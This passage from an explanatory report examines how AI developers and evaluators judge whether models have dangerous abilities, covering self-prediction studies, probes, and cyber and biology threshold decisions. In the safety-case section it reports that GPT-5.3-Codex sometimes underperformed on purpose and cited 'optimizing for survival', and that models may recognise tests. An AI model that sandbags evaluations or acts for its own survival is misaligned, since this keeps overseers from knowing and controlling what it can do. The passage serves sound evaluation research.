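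You can also know that you can do something without knowing what you will do. People with a word on the tip of their tongue are usually right that they know it, though they can't yet say it. Ackerman suggests that the two skills may also be separate in models, because the models that did well in the Second Chance Game were often not those that did well in his other experiment, the Delegate Game.

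In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a difficult question itself or pass it to a teammate, and tries to get as many questions right for the team as possible. A model that can tell which questions it will fail should pass those on. Ackerman measured how closely the models' choices matched their earlier results, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as length and topic. Across 17 models and model settings, the correlation was often positive but never above 0.3. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made its team more accurate than the better of the two members alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Several models also misread signs of difficulty, passing questions with numerical answers to the teammate more often even though they were better than average at those.

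These results suggest that some models can act on a weak signal of their own confidence. But the game had no outsider predicting the same model's success, so another model might also be able to infer that signal from the question.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done equally well, which makes these figures weaker evidence than they seem. The study also found no advantage for self-prediction in other settings, including one without any training.

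Positive results about anticipating words or choices don't carry over directly to ability, and negative results about lying or giving in to users don't show that a model can't judge its own arithmetic. The studies that bear most directly on ability mostly use questions that a model can answer in one reply. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason to expect less from a model's broader claims about itself. While a model processes a question, its internal states may contain information about how it will respond to that question, but they needn't represent how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. If ability is a success rate across many situations, as Jaster holds, those states may not represent ability either.

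### Reading confidence from internal states

Researchers can also look for signs of future success in a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. They often use a probe, a simple statistical program that learns to predict something from those numbers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), for example, trains probes on the states at the end of a prompt, before the model writes anything. If such a probe works, the model contains information about whether it will succeed, even if it doesn't use that information in its reports.

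But the information may not be specific to that model. Ashuach and colleagues gave the same questions to several models of similar size, then trained probes to predict a model's success from either its own internal states or those of another model. On the full question sets, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage.

The researchers suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage in using a model's own states to predict its success. Two models typically both succeeded or both failed on 75% to 80% of questions, so signs that one would succeed also tended to predict the other's success. When the researchers looked only at questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, each model's own states predicted its success slightly better than another model's did on factual questions, but not on mathematics. This makes sense if the difficulty of a mathematics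 problem depends mostly on the problem rather than the model, while models differ in which obscure facts they have memorised.

The factual advantage was small. In one comparison, the paper's figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for the probe on Gemma-2-9B's own states and 0.50 (chance) for the best probe on another model's states. An observer could hardly use such a weak signal to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

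Visible features of a question or answer can also explain a probe's success. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes models that had to write conclusions from premises. Ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the internal states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could see without a probe. Before the models answered, four features of the problem's difficulty also predicted success on new data better than any probe did.

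A probe is most useful before a model has answered. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a type of model that passes its calculations through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the answer would be correct. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so this estimate is fairly uncertain. Once a model has answered, the probability it assigned to its answer may be enough. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that these probabilities detected errors at least as well as probes did in all but very small models.

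More elaborate tools for reading internal states don't always help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three such tools and asked it to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the conversation alone.

A successful probe lets a developer read a model's confidence from its internal states without asking the model, so the result isn't a self-report.

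### Accurate reports without privileged access

A self-report can be accurate even if it gives no inside information. An experienced teacher may predict a pupil's exam result better than the pupil can, because she has seen many similar pupils take similar exams. Similarly, a model that has learned from text which problems are difficult for AI systems might make good predictions about itself. An observer who has checked those predictions against results could reasonably rely on them.

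Privileged access doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes, despite whatever special access humans have to their own minds.

But if a report is only a forecast, the observer should use the best forecaster available. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past results of eight models. It distinguished Llama3-70B's correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than the far larger model's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, other models' measured results best predicted which subjects would be hard for a model. When a model's report conflicts with a forecaster that has a better record, the observer has no reason to prefer the report just because the model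 is reporting on itself.

Forecasts based on other systems are least reliable when a system differs from them. If every earlier model failed to multiply 12-digit numbers, outsiders would have reason to predict that a new model will fail too, even if it is the first that can do it. Privileged access would be most valuable in such a case, because the new model could correct their prediction.

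## How developers and evaluators decide that an ability is present or absent

Developers must decide how to handle a new model before they know everything it can do. OpenAI and Anthropic publish frameworks that define levels of dangerous ability and require stronger safeguards at higher levels. A company can place a model at one of these levels without having seen it do what the level describes, because the decision depends on how much harm a mistake could do as well as on the evidence.

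### The cost of a mistake

Suppose that needless safeguards cost 1 unit, mostly in inconvenience to honest users, and that missing a dangerous ability costs 50. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability. Without safeguards, the expected cost is 50*p*. With safeguards that work perfectly, it is 1 − *p*, because they are needless only if the ability is absent. It therefore pays to act as if the ability is present when

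50*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/51 ≈ 2%

A developer who thinks there is a 3% probability that the model has the ability should add the safeguards, and can still truthfully say that the model probably lacks it. The threshold changes with the costs. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, it rises to 1/26, or about 4%.

Few testing programmes can reduce the probability that a model has an ability to below 2%. If an evaluator starts out thinking the probability is 50%, the model's failure brings it below 2% only if her tests would detect the ability, when present, more than about 98% of the time. If she starts at 10%, a detection rate of about 82% is enough.

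### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "High" level

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, and for the first time applied its safeguards for "High" ability in cybersecurity. A model at this level removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but could not rule it out.

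OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. It tests each skill with one benchmark:

| Benchmark | Skill | Scoring | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Finding and exploiting flaws | At least one success in 12 attempts | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | Average success rate over 3 attempts | 87% | 90% |
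| Cyber Range | Complete attacks on a simulated network | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

The Cyber Range rule is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 4% of its attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 16. OpenAI says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, lacked the consistency required for High. But on CVE-Bench, the two models differed by only about three runs out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. The Cyber Range results are better evidence that the new model was more capable.

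As a further precaution, OpenAI counts refused questions as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures, 71% if the evaluator discards them, as Harding and Sharadin would, and 80% under OpenAI's rule. The 80% probably overstates what the model can do, but under this rule refusals can't make the model look less capable than it is.

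GPT-5.3-Codex had therefore succeeded at tasks related to the High level, but not at the operations that define it. OpenAI acknowledges that its Cyber Range networks are not hardened targets with defenders who might interrupt an attack. The security company Irregular also tested the model on CyScenarioBench, which requires multi-stage operations under realistic constraints, and the model completed none of the scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High classification as a "conservative deployment posture".

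One of the three failures on the Cyber Range shows how much a result can depend on the success condition. The model had to reach its target without setting off too many alarms. It initially set off too many, but then found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and captured the target. OpenAI removed the key, the model failed in later attempts, and OpenAI recorded the result as a failure. Yet OpenAI calls the method realistic, and a real attacker who found such a key would be unlikely to consider the operation a failure.

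### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

Six months later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra at the next level, "Critical". A model is at this level in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding it, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, again without guidance, when given only a general goal.

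OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out this level. It based this on a few days of preliminary evaluations and on expert assessments, and the announcement described no specific success. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, this time citing successes. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and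 ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex, because Astra did the kind of thing that the threshold describes. But the definition refers to "many" systems, and the published examples cover only a few, so the conclusion still depends on generalizing from tested systems to untested ones. AISI later found that Astra took over a hardened test network in every completed run, which supports that generalization, though no defenders were watching the network.

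OpenAI required less evidence to take its first precautions than to state that Astra was at the Critical level. The calculation with *p* justifies this difference if the precautions have fairly small downsides. But OpenAI does expect Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at times, including the work of people who defend computer systems.

### One threshold reached and the next not

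Anthropic distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological ability, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities.

Testing either ability directly would mean having the model help to make a weapon, so Anthropic instead compared Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the two are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests. It also had several of the weaknesses that led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

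For CB-1, the company added safeguards without a demonstration of the dangerous ability itself. For CB-2, it relied on weaknesses it had observed and on an earlier judgement about a similar model. If that judgement was wrong, the new one probably is too. Small differences can also add up over several such comparisons. If each of five successive models is 5% better than the one before, the fifth is about 28% better than the original, though no single step looks important.

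The definition of the threshold matters as much as the tests. Anthropic's threshold for danger from new weapons used to be significant help for people who want to cause harm. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objects that it now covers only replacing scarce experts, which is harder for a model to do. A model could therefore fall below the new threshold with abilities that would have put it above the old one. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* accepts the comparison with Mythos as reasonable, but complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy have become too easy to separate the models, which leaves the company relying on impressions.

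### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One way to make such a case is to argue that the system is unable to cause the harm, so that it would be safe even if someone tried to misuse it. An inability argument usually has this form:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain ability.
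2. A system with that ability would pass a certain test.
3. This system failed the test.
4. So it lacks the ability and cannot cause the harm.

The second step depends on three assumptions about elicitation. The model must try its best during the test. The prompt, tools and budget must be at least as good as anything an attacker could arrange, including methods that people invent after release. The tester must also run enough attempts to rule out bad luck.

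Evaluators can make some of these assumptions more plausible. To test how well models run covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, so refusals were less likely to hide the ability. When GPT-5.3-Codex gave up or asked for hints during a test, the security firm Irregular resumed the run.

Deliberate failure is harder to rule out. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose when answering questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Yet OpenAI used low test results to rule out the High level for a different ability, improving AI systems. One of the two tests had 20 problems and counted one attempt at each. The model may well lack the ability, but OpenAI's conclusion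 assumes that it tried on those problems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats this assumption as a claim that needs its own argument. The first claim in its case about misaligned models is that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic acknowledges that covert abilities might be stronger than it believes, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

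Inability arguments can also fail at the first step, which is to show that the harm requires the missing ability. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument and objected that AI could add to the danger by substantially speeding up AI research before it could fully automate that research. If METR is right, the harm does not require the ability that Anthropic said was missing.

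METR also thought that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model provided little evidence. The sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because the model had since fallen short in METR's own tests and nobody had publicly reported using it to automate an important field. The lack of reports is weak evidence just after a release, but it becomes stronger as more people try the model, as long as those who succeed would report it.

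### What a failed trial with novices leaves open

To find out whether a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work, a developer can test people working with and without it. The ability then belongs to the person and the model together. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models from the summer of 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

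Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people in either group succeeded that the result doesn't rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the experiment for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the experiment had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If an evaluator had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, learning only that the difference was not statistically significant should lower her probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

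Combining the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 13% chance that the models more than doubled the success rate. Someone who considers a doubling dangerous, and a missed danger 50 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard, should still add safeguards after this "negative" result.

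Other measurements also suggest some benefit. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they completed the cell culture task about six days earlier. They may not have used the models as well as possible, since 40% never uploaded a picture of their work and all had only four hours of training with the models. But those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, so poor elicitation was probably not the only problem.

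In another experiment, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The novices worked entirely on a computer, so they didn't need steady hands or a trained eye for healthy cells. Neither experiment shows what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their experiment as an estimate of the worst case.

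### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Companies sometimes use a model's assessments as evidence of what it can do, though they don't usually settle the question by asking it. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI does all the work by itself). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and no measured area had reached AL5.

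Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. These ratings are self-reports in a loose sense, and models often overrate finished work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

Suppose Claude really led 15% of the work, and the rating models recognised 90% of those cases but also wrongly put 15% of the rest at AL4. The index would then be about 26%. The February figure is some evidence against errors this large, because if the models had wrongly put 15% of other work at AL4, the index would have been far above 1% even if Claude had led nothing. But this assumes that the same models rated similar work in both months. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where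 AI does large parts of a task under close direction, so there may have been many more borderline cases to misjudge.

Even a perfectly accurate index would measure how Anthropic uses Claude, not what Claude can do. The share could rise because employees became more willing to delegate, or stay low because they didn't trust a capable model. The share is also compatible with Anthropic's statement five days later that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting" for its researchers, since people still choose and supervise the work that Claude leads.

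The existing outside checks cover related questions, but they don't check the ratings of six months of office records. METR's review of the February risk report came out in May, before the index existed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as external testers of that model, and Anthropic reports that outside testing agreed with its conclusion about AI research.

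Anthropic has promised a more direct check by independent evaluators. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to have them verify its safety practices and monitor important measurements. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they are to have access comparable to employees'. With that access, they could rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings, then compare the two sets of ratings.
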